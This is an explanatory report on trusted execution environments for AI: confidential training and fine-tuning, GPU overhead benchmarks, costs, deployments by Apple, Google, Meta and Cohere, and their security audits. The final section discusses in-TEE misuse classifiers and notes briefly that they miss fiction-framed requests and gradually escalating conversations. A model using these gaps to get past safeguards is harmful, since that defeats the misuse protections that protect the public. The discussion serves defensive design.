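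A model's owner can run approved code on an ordinary server. A TEE is useful when researchers want to hide their data from the owner, or want proof that the owner ran their code on the right model. A TEE can't make an unwilling owner approve the experiment, so Beers and Toner suggest that legislation could require companies to accept important research.

The developer may also want to hide the architecture. This is difficult if researchers receive raw activations, because a list of 8,192 numbers reveals the model's width. An interface could instead accept a request for "a layer about halfway through" and return only the output of a small classifier trained on the activations. However, researchers who trace a behaviour through specific components need to know which components exist, so hiding the architecture would rule out some of the most informative experiments.

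### Fine-tuning with two owners

Suppose the hospital wants to adapt the developer's model to its patient notes, but the developer won't share the weights and the hospital won't share the notes. *Navigating the Designs of Privacy-Preserving Fine-tuning for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that splitting the training between the two parties may not protect the notes, because the developer could try to reconstruct them from the activations or gradients it receives. With a TEE, the two can follow the procedure for a double-blind evaluation, with a training program in place of the test.

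They also have to agree on who gets the result. The fine-tuned weights are close to a copy of the developer's model and may contain memorised passages from the notes. There are three main options:

- The developer gets the result. *VeilTune* (2026) proposes this for a LoRA adapter on a public model. The developer may then be able to extract patient data from the adapter unless the training limits what it can memorise. *VeilTune* also considers an attack in the other direction, in which the data owner adds public sentences to the training data and uses them as extra queries to copy the adapter.
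- The hospital gets the result. If this means the full weights, the developer has lost its model. The hospital could receive only an adapter, which is of little use without the original model.
- Neither party gets a readable copy. The result stays encrypted, and the key broker releases the key only to a TEE that both have approved.

The third option gives both sides the most protection. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) tests a similar arrangement for running an adapter on a public model. The customer cannot read the adapter, and the adapter's owner cannot read the prompts or answers. Attestation showed that the cloud platform in the experiment was out of date, and the attestation policy had to make an exception for it, which a key broker that protects real secrets should not do.

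*Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (Chen, Dethise and colleagues, 2024) describes Citadel++, a system for training with several owners. In one example, a biotech company needs data from hospitals to improve a drug-design model. The company wants to hide its training code as well as its weights, so the hospitals cannot check the code for leaks.

Citadel++ puts each hospital's data in a separate TEE, where the company's code calculates gradients. Another TEE combines the gradients and updates the model. The company's code runs in a sandbox, a restricted area with no network connection and its own file system. The gradients can leave only through open-source code that adds enough noise to satisfy differential privacy. The earlier Citadel (2021) required each data owner to read and approve the code that handled its data, and it could not use GPUs.

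The sandbox added 3.6% overhead when training a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. Chen and colleagues found Citadel++ as efficient as ordinary federated learning, in which data owners train a shared model without sending their data to each other. It was up to 113 times faster than earlier privacy-preserving systems on GPUs in TEEs, and up to 543 times faster on CPUs, partly because the earlier systems were so slow. The results show that two sides can train together without reading each other's data or code, but only if the hardware is secure, because Chen and colleagues exclude side channels and physical attacks. The results don't establish how much overhead to expect when fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights.

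### Weights that even their owner cannot read

Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose two ways to withhold a dangerous model's weights even from its owner, so that neither a dishonest employee nor someone using a stolen account could copy them.

The first is to train on ordinary servers with stronger security, encrypt the finished weights for use in a TEE, and immediately destroy all unencrypted copies. Engineers keep their debuggers and fast network connections. But the weights are readable in the servers' memory throughout training, which can last months. Nobody can prove afterwards that every unencrypted copy is gone, because a record of deletion covers only the copies someone knew about.

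The second approach is to do all the training in a TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the design open, but the basic procedure would be fairly simple. A program in the TEE would choose random starting weights, create an encryption key and encrypt every checkpoint before saving it. It would take in training data and release only a few measurements, such as the model's error rate. This removes the period when an attacker could copy readable weights, but makes a failed training run much harder to diagnose.

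Early tests made confidential training look impractical. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, had to imitate the encryption between GPUs in software, because NVIDIA had not yet released suitable drivers. If n GPUs exchange gradients k times in each training step, the number of encryption and decryption operations per GPU is

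```
4 × k × (n − 1)
```

For GPT-2-XL on four GPUs, k was 142, which gives 1,704 operations per step. Training took 41.6 times as long with encryption as without it. Sending the gradients in fewer, larger batches reduced this to about three times.

Newer GPUs have hardware for this encryption. On eight B200s, Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode made training steps 13% longer for a model with 41 billion weights, and 11% longer for a model with about 43 billion weights that uses only some of them for each token. The two studies divided the work between GPUs differently, so the improvement is not entirely due to the hardware. Asad and Grunseid timed training steps on a single server and did not report a complete training run. The largest models train on thousands of GPUs across many servers, where confidential mode blocks the usual fast connections. For now, a developer of such a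 model would probably have to use hardened training and destroy the copies.

Full training in a TEE would also need rules that the owner cannot change alone. If the company can approve any program on its own, it can approve one that prints the weights. It could require approval from, say, three of five people, including some from outside the company. The same people would have to approve any increase in the output limit.

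Even then, a company that still had its training code and data could train a similar model outside the TEE. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, which would be too expensive for a dishonest employee but not for the company.

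## What the protection costs in speed and money

A GPU does arithmetic almost as fast in confidential mode as in ordinary mode. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, measured matrix multiplication on an NVIDIA B300 at 99.8% of its ordinary speed. But the same GPU lost between 1% and 28% of its throughput (tokens per second) when it served language models. Nearly all of the loss comes from communication between the CPU and the GPU or between GPUs.

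### Where the time goes

In confidential mode, large transfers between the processor and the GPU slow to about a fifth of their usual speed. On the B300, Yin and Wang measured 11.3 gigabytes per second instead of 55.5. The encryption arithmetic explains only part of the slowdown. Secure transfers within a single session between a program and the GPU also have to run one at a time. Turning off the processor's widest encryption instructions slowed transfers by only 3.4%, while the transfer rate roughly tripled when several processes sent data at once.

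Once the weights are on the GPU, a chat sends little data this way, but the processor still has to send the GPU commands. Each step that produces a token consists of many small jobs, and the driver sends an encrypted command for each. Asad and Grunseid, of the confidential computing vendor Confidential.ai, found that submitting one job to a B200 took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode and 3.45 in ordinary mode. A model with 9 billion weights needed about 185 submissions per step in vLLM. The slower submissions added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.51.

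Programmers can avoid most of this delay with a CUDA graph, a recording of many jobs that the processor submits all at once. In a synthetic test with 181 jobs, confidential mode made each step take 2.41 times as long without a graph and 1.04 times as long with one. vLLM already used graphs in the test above, but it split the recording at every attention layer, so 185 submissions remained.

Confidential mode also stops the serving program from copying the last token back to the processor while the GPU works on the next one, as it normally does. Instead, the processor waits for each copy to finish, even if the program is written not to wait. Asad and Grunseid ran an 8-billion-weight model on a B200 with 64 simultaneous requests, using the standard version of SGLang, another serving program. With confidential mode on, the GPU was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%, and throughput fell by 39%.

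The two studies disagree about which delay matters most in vLLM. Asad and Grunseid attribute the loss to the submissions. Yin and Wang tested a larger model on the B300 and traced almost all of the loss to small copies for which the program set aside new memory each time, which took 1,389 microseconds each instead of 32. They inferred this from timings inside the virtual machine and could not see what the GPU's copy hardware was doing, so the question is still open.

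Encrypting NVLink traffic also slows models that run on several GPUs. Asad and Grunseid found that copies between B200s were 11% to 18% slower and small writes took about four times as long, a larger loss than the reply on NVIDIA's forum suggested. The effect on a model depends on how the operator divides it among the GPUs. When two GPUs shared each attention calculation, they had to exchange partial results for the whole prompt, and the loss grew from 9% with 4,000-token prompts to 14.5% with 32,000-token prompts. For a different model, whose attention calculations each stayed on one GPU, the loss shrank from 11% to 2% over the same range.

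### Why large batches hide the cost

If a step normally takes t milliseconds and confidential mode adds c, the share of throughput lost is

```
p = c / (t + c)
```

For the 9-billion-weight model above, with a batch of eight requests, this gives a loss of 2.28 / 6.79, or 34%. If the server handles many more requests at once, so that a step takes 20 milliseconds, but the number of submissions stays the same, the loss falls to about 10%, because every request in the batch shares the same delay.

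Longer answers similarly reduce the overhead per token when a model runs on several GPUs, because most of the exposed traffic between the GPUs occurs while the model processes the prompt. On eight B200s, Asad and Grunseid found a loss of 14% for answers of 256 tokens and about 3% for answers of 2,048.

A faster GPU increases the percentage lost, because it shortens t without changing c. Yin and Wang measured a loss of about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300, with similar software. The percentage could therefore rise with each generation of GPUs unless the link or the software improves too.

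Protection may barely reduce throughput on a lightly used server, though each answer may still take longer. When Yin and Wang sent a B300 only 1.19 requests per second, protection reduced throughput by 1.1%, because the GPU had enough idle time to make up for the delays.

### Loading and swapping models

The slow link matters most when a server loads weights. A 70-billion-weight model (140 gigabytes) fits on one B300. At the rates that Yin and Wang measured, the transfer takes

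```
ordinary mode:      140 / 55.5 = 2.5 seconds
confidential mode:  140 / 11.3 = 12.4 seconds
```

An extra ten seconds per model load would take up more than 3% of a server's time if it loaded a different model every five minutes, but would hardly matter if it loaded one model and ran it for weeks.

Real loading can take much longer because of the software. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model of 59 gibibytes, took 287 seconds to load in confidential mode with vLLM's default loader. Yin and Wang cut this to 8.4 seconds with a loader that opens eight secure sessions in advance and sends data through all of them. Both times are for confidential mode, so the 34-fold difference, which they call a slowdown, measures the benefit of a better loader, not how much the protection slows loading.

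In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025), Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues at the University of Murcia and IBM Research tested a server that constantly swaps models. It served three models of 7 to 8 billion weights each from one H100 that could hold only one model at a time. Throughput was 45% to 70% higher in ordinary mode, so confidential mode reduced it by 31% to 41%. With a 40-second limit, the confidential server answered 50% of requests in time and the ordinary one answered 70%. With an 80-second limit, both answered more than 90% in time.

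### Recovering the speed

Much of the loss comes from software designed for ordinary GPUs. The simplest fix is to stop vLLM from overlapping copies with computation. Overlapping normally saves about 3 milliseconds per step, but on the B300 in confidential mode it added about 4. With 128 simultaneous requests to a 27-billion-parameter model, turning it off raised throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second. Ordinary mode reached 4,522, so the loss shrank from 21% to 9%.

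A better repair moves the waiting to a separate thread so that the main program can prepare the next step. With 512 requests, this raised throughput from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, compared with 6,020 in ordinary mode. By Yin and Wang's own figures, the repair reached 92% of ordinary speed and closed about half of the gap, although they describe it as closing up to 92% of the gap.

Asad and Grunseid made the same change in SGLang, along with two others. They stopped it from requesting a kind of processor memory that their confidential virtual machines did not support, and they replaced the unreliable GPU timer that SGLang's tuning software used to choose the fastest version of each calculation. A 72-billion-weight model on one B200 then lost less than 1% of its speed in most tests and 6.5% in the worst.

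The comparison with the earlier loss of 39% is imperfect because that loss was for a model with 8 billion weights, whose shorter steps make any delay more visible. A separate measurement gives better evidence that the repair works. In that test, the repair cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as in ordinary mode. The released versions of the serving programs did not yet include the separate thread as standard, so anyone renting a confidential GPU should check for it.

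### Comparing the benchmarks

The earliest of these GPU studies, *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024), reported an overhead below 7% for most typical requests. For small models on an H100, the delay before the first token rose by 18% to 19%, but for the smallest this meant 29 milliseconds instead of 24, which nobody would notice. A 70-billion-weight model showed no measurable slowdown, but it produced only about 2.5 tokens per second with or without the protection, so the GPU's own work took long enough to hide almost any delay.

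Chrapek and colleagues measured a performance loss of 4% to 8% on an H100. For Intel processors, their headline figures are a throughput loss of less than 10% and a latency (time per token) increase of less than 20%, though some TDX tests lost almost 11%. Most of the slowdown on processors comes from encrypting memory and running in a virtual machine. A customer who already rents ordinary virtual machines would therefore lose only 3% to 7% by switching to TDX on a single processor.

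Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found larger losses on the same generation of GPU. Throughput fell by 15% and 17.5% for two models. The paper reports these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by confidential throughput instead of ordinary throughput. Its percentages equal the extra capacity an operator would need to make up the loss.

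The delay before the first token also rose by 22% and 28% in Wang and colleagues' test, but a properly sized service would not have such long delays. They sent the smaller model ten requests per second, but in a separate test the server completed only about 1.5 per second, even in ordinary mode. The average wait for a first token in ordinary mode was 280 seconds, and requests probably spent most of that time in a queue.

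The table gives every loss as a share of ordinary throughput.

| Study | Affiliation | Hardware | Model and load | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Phala Network, Fudan University, io.net | 1 H100 | 8 billion weights, one request at a time | 7% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | ETH Zurich, with support from Intel | Intel processors with TDX or SGX | Llama 2, various loads | Mostly under 10% |
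| Chrapek and colleagues | As above | 1 H100 | Llama 2, 7 billion weights, various loads | 4–8% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | University of Murcia, IBM Research | 1 H100 | Three small models, constant swapping | 31–41% |
| Wang and colleagues | Anonym (Mozilla) | 1 H100 | 7 and 30 billion weights, overloaded | 15% and 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Confidential.ai | 1 B200 | 8 billion weights, standard SGLang | 34–39% |
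| Asad and Grunseid | As above | 8 B200s | 229 billion weights, repaired SGLang, long answers | About 3% |
| Yin and Wang | Phala Network | 1 B300 | Several models, standard vLLM | 1–28% |
| NVIDIA | NVIDIA | B300 server | 397 billion weights, repaired SGLang, 4 to 256 requests | 1–7.5% |

NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of ordinary performance. Its results range from 92.5% to 99% and average about 96%. NVIDIA tested with the repaired software. It ran the ordinary system without SGLang's symmetric-memory option, which can speed up communication between GPUs, so the gap might be larger against a fully tuned ordinary server. NVIDIA also recorded the delay before the first token but left it out of the published table.

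The state of the software explains much of the spread in results on Blackwell GPUs. It may also explain why Wang and colleagues found a larger loss than Chrapek and colleagues did on an H100, but they did not trace the cause. Yin and Wang ran each B300 test only once, on borrowed machines, so the smaller differences they measured may be noise.

Phala Network, Confidential.ai and NVIDIA all sell confidential computing, so their low figures deserve some caution, although two of them also published losses of 28% and 39%. For a large model on one well-tuned Blackwell server, it seems reasonable to plan for a loss of 2% to 8%. An operator who installs standard software and doesn't test it could lose a third.

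### What the benchmarks leave out

None of these studies measured a very large model spread over many machines. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 gigabytes per second between confidential GPU machines, compared with 40 between ordinary ones. In one failed configuration, Yin and Wang saw traffic between GPUs drop to about 10 megabytes per second. A model that constantly exchanges partial results would be very slow at either of these reduced rates.

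The tests also don't cover long agent sessions. An agent may work for hours, and whenever it pauses to wait for a tool, the server may move its key-value cache to the processor's memory to make room for other users. Yin and Wang tested this kind of move. Bringing a cache back raised the delay before the next token from 405 to 935 milliseconds, and turning off overlapping reduced it to 413. The result is encouraging, but the model was small, with 3 billion weights. Asad and Grunseid tested prompts of up to about 32,000 tokens, and an agent can accumulate far more.

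For training, the evidence is limited to single servers. When Asad and Grunseid trained the same 41-billion-weight model with 8-bit numbers, which developers use to save time, confidential mode made each step 24% longer, more than the 11% and 13% increases described in the previous section. The 8-bit format speeds up the arithmetic but not the encrypted traffic, so the traffic takes up a larger share of the step.

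### From lost speed to a larger bill

Suppose a service needs 1,000 GPUs in ordinary mode. If confidential mode loses a share p of throughput, the service needs

```
1,000 / (1 − p)
```

A service that needs 1,000 GPUs without the protection needs 1,064 if the protection cuts each GPU's throughput by 6%. It needs 64 extra GPUs rather than 60 because the extra ones are slower too. It would need 1,031 GPUs at a 3% loss, 1,213 at 17.5%, and 1,640 at 39%.

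Some cloud companies also charge more per machine. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM pricing* lists a surcharge of about $0.98 per hour for an H100, plus small amounts for processor cores and memory. The total is about $1.10 per hour for a machine with one H100, 26 virtual cores and 234 gibibytes of memory. CloudOptimo's *a3 highgpu 1g vs a3 highgpu 4g*, a third-party price comparison, lists the same machine without the protection at $8,076 per month, or about $11.06 per hour, so the surcharge is about 10%.

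Microsoft appears to charge nothing extra for the protection in at least one region. The price tracker CloudPrice lists Microsoft's confidential H100 machine at $6.98 per hour in East US 2 (*Standard NCC40ads H100 v5*), the same price as the ordinary machine of the same size (*Standard NC40ads H100 v5*).

At Google's prices, the 1,000 ordinary machines cost about $8.1 million per month, and the 1,064 confidential ones cost about $9.4 million, or 17% more. At Microsoft's prices, the bill rises by only 6%, from $5.1 million to $5.4 million. A customer of this size would probably negotiate a discount, and both estimates leave out staff time.

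### When a processor is cheaper

A small service may not need a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues compared the cost of a million tokens from the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 on a confidential H100 and on Intel processors with TDX. They priced the processors at Google's spot rates, the discounted prices for spare capacity.

The GPU cost up to twice as much per token when handling one request at a time, because an H100 is expensive by the hour and a single request leaves most of it idle. The difference shrank as the batch grew and disappeared at 128 requests. With longer prompts, it disappeared at smaller batch sizes. With a batch of four, the GPU went from 86% more expensive to 10% cheaper when the prompts doubled in length.

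Larger models run slowly on processors. Llama 2 with 70 billion weights needed two processors, and under TDX it took more than 200 milliseconds per token, which is slower than most people read. TDX also handled memory poorly across two processors, adding 12% to 24% to the time per token in tests with the smaller versions of Llama 2. With SGX, the overhead reached 230%.

A clinic that summarises a few short letters an hour with a small model would probably pay less using a CPU. The CPU also encrypts its memory, which the H100 GPU does not. A hospital group with hundreds of simultaneous users, long records or a larger model would do better with GPUs. The point at which GPUs become cheaper will have moved since 2025, because the estimate depends on spot prices and on one small, old model.

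## Where TEEs are used in production and why most AI services do without them

Many services could accept a throughput loss of a few per cent, and some very large ones now run in TEEs. Apple, Google, Meta and Cohere have described services that hide users' prompts from the company running the service. Using TEEs to protect a developer's weights on someone else's machines is newer, and the evidence for it is mostly designs and product announcements. It is harder to tell whether frontier developers use TEEs in the fleets that serve most of their customers, because a company can protect its weights this way without disclosing it.

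### Apple's and Google's private clouds

Apple launched Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. It designed the service to hide those requests from everyone, including its own administrators.

The original servers use Apple's own chips and are not TEEs in the strict sense. A TEE isolates one part of a machine from the rest, while Apple tries to make the whole machine trustworthy. Each server runs only software that Apple has approved and published, keeps no user data after answering, and gives administrators no way to look inside. The user's device checks the server's software before sending anything, so the system still depends on attestation.

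In June 2026, Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, where the servers do use TEEs. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, they combine Intel TDX, NVIDIA's confidential mode and Google's Titan security chip. NVIDIA says the GPUs are Blackwells. The models are Apple's, built with technology from Google's Gemini family.

Apple now has to hide user data from Google as well, and it doesn't rely on the TEE alone. It keeps a permanent ledger of every Google machine in the service, which should make it harder to pass off an attacker's computer as one of them. Any component that could leak user data must have its software attested through at least two independent vendors, so a key stolen from one vendor should not be enough to fake a server. Apple also wants the host's software to be open to inspection, because a hostile host could spy on a TEE through side channels. Patil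 and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple and Google built an open-source host system for this purpose.

Outsiders can examine much of the original service. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a security guide, a bug bounty and a virtual test environment, which auditors and selected researchers could use before the public release. Apple has promised similar access to the Google version, including live servers in a research mode. But the Google version began as a preview, and Apple planned to add the full set of protections over the summer. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that the updated security guide was due later in the year, and that the companies had not disclosed the service's capacity or regions.

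Google's Private AI Compute runs models too large for the company's Pixel 10 phones (SiliconANGLE, *Google details cloud-based Private AI Compute system for securing Pixel data*, 2025). The servers that receive and route requests are confidential virtual machines on AMD processors. The models run on TPUs, for which Google claims only properties "comparable to a typical TEE" (*Private AI Compute in the cloud*, 2025). Nobody can open a command line on these machines. A relay run by another company hides the user's network address, and anonymous tokens keep the user's identity separate from the request.

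Google hired NCC Group to review the system, and Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) describe the results in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*. The review took 100 person-days and did not cover the AMD-based confidential computing platform or the phone apps. The reviewers found that timing differences in the relay could, under particular conditions, reveal who a user was, but they rated this hard to exploit.

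More importantly, Anderson and colleagues conclude that the design protects users well from a rogue administrator, but not if Google "as a whole organization" decides to expose their data. The phone encrypts its request so that only the holder of a private key can read it. An internal Google service holds that key and uses it only for servers that present a valid token. Borg Prime, the system that manages tasks across Google's network, issues the token after checking a server's attestation report. Google could therefore make Borg Prime approve an altered server that copies every request.

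They consider this unavoidable because Google designs the TPUs. It is unavoidable for the chip, but Google could still make abuse easier to detect. At launch, Google published hashes of its server programs, which let outsiders notice when a program changes but not see what it does. It planned to let experts inspect the attestation evidence in a later release.

### Meta's Private Processing

WhatsApp encrypts messages between users so that Meta cannot read them. Sending them to an ordinary AI server would break that protection, so Meta built Private Processing, which it first used to summarise messages and suggest replies. In May 2026, Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* announced Incognito Chat, which uses the same system for whole conversations with Meta's assistant. The feature was still rolling out in August, according to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat*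 (2026).

Private Processing uses TEEs in the strict sense. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes confidential virtual machines on AMD processors with H100 GPUs in confidential mode. A relay hides the user's network address from Meta. The phone then compares the TEE's measurement with a public log hosted by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, and encrypts the request with a key that only the phone and the TEE hold.

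Meta acknowledges that the H100 encrypts neither its memory nor its NVLink traffic. It finds some reassurance in NVLink's speed and the lack of commercial equipment for tapping it. This reassurance is weak, because TEE.fail built its own memory tap from second-hand parts.

Two firms audited the system before its launch. NCC Group reported 21 issues and Trail of Bits 28, according to Heise's *Writing Help*. NCC Group (2025) worked mainly by reading source code, and also examined the GPU settings and the logging. Trail of Bits rated eight of its findings as high severity. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains four flaws that would have let an attacker pass attestation and still get at users' messages:

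- The system loaded some settings after the hardware had taken its measurement. A malicious employee could have used a setting called LD_PRELOAD to make the approved program load extra code, such as code that logged every message.
- The measurement left out the ACPI tables, which tell an operating system what hardware the machine has. A hostile hypervisor could have listed an invented device, and the virtual machine would have given that device access to protected memory.
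- The phone accepted the firmware version stated in the attestation report without comparing it to AMD's signed certificate. Old firmware with a known flaw could have claimed to be up to date.
- The report contained no fresh number from the phone. An attacker who broke into one TEE once could have reused its report and stolen keys on a fake server for as long as they liked.

Meta fixed 16 of the 28 issues completely and four partly, and explained why it left eight minor ones unfixed. Trail of Bits attributes the flaws to how Meta built the system, not to TEEs as such, but expects other companies to make the same mistakes. It also found that outsiders still could not fully reproduce the system's software images.

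The public log has had problems too. According to TechRepublic, the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of the log in May 2026 and found that 30 were still in their initial state and 10 had never been set up. This casts doubt on whether the log was working as an outside check, though it doesn't show that Meta could read anyone's chats.

### Cohere's Model Vault

Cohere's Model Vault gives each business customer its own deployment of Cohere's models, so a software bug can't send one customer's data to another. In September 2026, Cohere added a version that runs in a TEE, with Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP on the processor and NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode. This version is designed to hide the customer's data from both Cohere and the cloud company. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that it costs no more than the standard version.

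Cohere registers the approved measurements with Intel's verification service and says every answer comes with an attestation report. Kerner found it unclear whether the attestation check happens for each request or only when the machine starts. Cohere also plans to publish the source code of its serving software so that auditors can confirm that it doesn't log or leak data. Until then, customers have to trust Cohere about much of what the software does.

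| Service | Meant to hide prompts from | TEE in the strict sense? | What outsiders can check | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple PCC on Apple chips | Apple | No, Apple secures the whole machine | Published software, test environment | Early access for auditors, bug bounty |
| Apple PCC on Google Cloud | Apple and Google | Yes | Open-source host system, with published software and live test servers promised | Research programme promised |
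| Google Private AI Compute | Google | Processors yes, TPUs no | Hashes of server programs | NCC Group |
| Meta Private Processing | Meta | Yes | Public log, but software hard to reproduce | NCC Group and Trail of Bits |
| Cohere Model Vault | Cohere and the cloud company | Yes | Attestation reports, with source code promised | Planned once the code is public |

### Weights on someone else's machines

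A developer has a different reason to use a TEE when its model runs on machines it doesn't control. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list three such cases: a rented cloud, a customer's own servers, and small data centres placed close to users to reduce delays.

Apple runs its models in TEEs on Google Cloud's machines. Apple presents this as protection for users, but the same isolation should also stop Google's administrators from copying the weights out of memory. The arrangement is a weak test of weight protection, though, because Google supplied much of the technology behind the models and has less reason than most companies to steal them.

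The evidence of production use on customers' own servers is weaker. Google announced in 2025 that organisations could run Gemini on their own premises through Google Distributed Cloud, with NVIDIA's confidential mode protecting the model. The announcement shows that the product exists, but not how many customers use it, who controls the keys, or whether anyone has tried to extract the weights. OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, which would also suit clouds confined to one country, is still a preliminary specification. NVIDIA's reference design for what it calls confidential AI factories is a blueprint, so it isn't evidence that anyone has built one.

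Developers may be right to move slowly here, because a customer who owns the server can attack its memory directly. A developer can reasonably accept this risk for a model that will soon be out of date, but not for its most dangerous model.

### The main fleets of frontier developers

When someone uses an ordinary AI chatbot, the provider can usually read the conversation. In the commentary *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026), the legal scholar Christakis and his co-authors treat Meta's Incognito Chat as the first mass-market chatbot that prevents this, and ask whether OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI might follow for some of their services.

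A TEE can protect either weights or prompts without protecting the other, so a provider that can read prompts may still be protecting its weights. Some frontier developers already serve capable models in systems that also hide prompts from the provider. Incognito Chat runs Meta's Muse Spark, and Google uses Private AI Compute for its latest Gemini models. These examples show that the approach can work for a popular feature, but not what share of either company's traffic it covers. Anthropic has published a detailed design with Pattern Labs, but that doesn't show how it runs Claude.

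### Why adoption has been slow

NVIDIA's first GPUs with a confidential mode date from 2022, and support has spread unevenly since. Meta's white paper describes a service built on H100s and lists encrypted NVLink on newer GPUs as something still to evaluate. InfoQ reported that Google Cloud's confidential machines with the RTX PRO 6000, a cheaper alternative to the H100, were still in preview in July 2026. Confidential mode also blocks the fast connections usually used by models that need several machines.

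Companies that use their own AI chips can't use NVIDIA's protection on them. Google extended its server security architecture to TPUs only with the sixth generation, Trillium. A developer that runs one model on both NVIDIA GPUs and a cloud company's own chips needs a separate way to isolate, attest and audit each type of chip.

Engineers also lose their usual tools, such as reading a crashed server's memory and the requests it was handling. By default, Google lets no data leave the protected environment. It removes user data from crash files as far as it can and uses controls such as requiring two people to approve access. Where it needs to know how people use a feature, it collects anonymous statistics. Meta's white paper has separate sections on logs, remote diagnostics and GPU metrics. Each of these substitutes takes time to build and is another possible leak for the auditors to examine.

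Frequent releases add to the work. Google has to publish the hash of each new server program before the program handles traffic, and Meta's phones reject software that is missing from the public log. A company that changes its serving code several times a day would need to automate these steps. Engineers are tempted to leave settings out of the measurement so that they can change them without a new release, but an attacker can then change those settings too, as the LD_PRELOAD flaw shows.

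Few people know how to build these systems well. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) reports eight serious flaws in the service Meta's engineers built, found in a review that took 12 weeks of work. NCC Group spent another 115 person-days reviewing the same service. A smaller company would struggle to pay for two such audits, let alone repeat them after every major change.

A developer that owns both the model and the machines has the least incentive to use a TEE. A TEE would still protect its weights from dishonest employees and intruders, which is why RAND recommends one for the most dangerous models. But the developer can get part of that protection from ordinary access controls, and customers won't see the difference.

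Hiding the prompts also has a commercial cost. Christakis et al. point out that Meta can't use Incognito Chat conversations to train models or choose advertisements, because it can't read them. The assistant also keeps no memory of a conversation after it ends, so it can't learn a user's preferences. Meta accepted these limits for WhatsApp, where it had already promised that it couldn't read messages. OpenAI and Anthropic made no such promise when they built ChatGPT and Claude, so they have less to lose by continuing to read users' conversations.

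This difference in incentives probably explains why companies do or don't use TEEs better than the technical problems do, at least for the largest companies. Apple, Google and Meta overcame the same difficulties with debugging, releases and hardware for products whose users expected their data to stay private. For a company with fewer engineers, the technical work alone may rule out TEEs.

### Misuse monitoring when nobody can read the prompts

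Providers have a better reason than advertising to read prompts, which is to find people who are trying to make weapons, break into computers or copy the model, and users who may harm themselves. This requires access to the text. Programs called classifiers typically sort conversations into harmless and suspicious ones, then staff review the worst cases and may ban the user or contact the police.

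Customers increasingly want the opposite. Kerner cites reports from September 2026 that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models after a change to its data retention policy. Booz Allen barred the models from proprietary cybersecurity work, which a misuse classifier might well flag.

One compromise is to run the monitoring inside the TEE. In Incognito Chat, according to Christakis and his co-authors, the model is trained to refuse some requests, and separate classifiers check both prompts and answers. If either stops a request, the TEE encrypts the refusal and sends it to the user like any other reply. A user who keeps trying to get around the restrictions temporarily loses access. Meta decides how strict the classifiers are but doesn't learn when they trigger. It also tries to hide how much data passes to and from them, since that could reveal their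 results. Google similarly runs its safety filters in TEEs, where they check answers against its policies and look for copyrighted text.

These classifiers can stop a harmful answer, but they don't alert anyone. If a user describes plans to attack a school, the model may refuse to help, but no person will see the message unless the user reports it. The classifiers also miss ambiguous requests, new tricks, harmful requests presented as fiction, and long conversations that gradually become dangerous. Classifiers outside sealed systems miss these too, but a provider that can read conversations may find the failures and retrain the classifier on them. In a sealed system, the provider has to rely on its own tests and user reports.

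A provider could let the classifier send out a short alert. An alert that gives only one of eight categories carries at most three bits of information about the conversation. The difficulty is that most alerts would be false. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day, of which 100 are truly dangerous, and its classifier catches 90% of those but wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000:

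```
correct alerts:  100 × 0.9            = 90
false alerts:    100,000,000 × 0.001  ≈ 100,000
```

Staff could do little with 100,090 alerts that contained no text. If the alerts included the text, they would expose private conversations of about 100,000 innocent people a day.

A second check inside the boundary would help. Gloria Z, a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligent AI, suggests sending flagged conversations to another private AI system that decides what to do with them. If that system were as accurate as the first classifier and made unrelated mistakes, the alerts would fall to about 81 correct and 100 false a day, few enough for people to review. Two AI systems often make the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller. Statistics could also show a provider trends without identifying users,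 such as a doubling this week in requests about a certain pathogen.

Alerts bring back some of the problem TEEs were supposed to solve, because whoever controls the classifier decides what it looks for. A provider, or a government putting pressure on one, could replace a filter for bomb-making with a filter for political dissent. Attestation would reveal that the classifier had changed, but outsiders would need to see the classifier to know what the change did. Publishing it would help attackers practise evading it in private. An independent auditor could examine it confidentially, but users would also have to trust the auditor.

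An anonymous relay like the ones Meta and Google use would also make copying the model harder to detect, because it would hide many of the links between accounts that exposed the distillation campaigns against Claude. Detection is easier for a business service such as Model Vault, because the provider at least knows which company it is serving.

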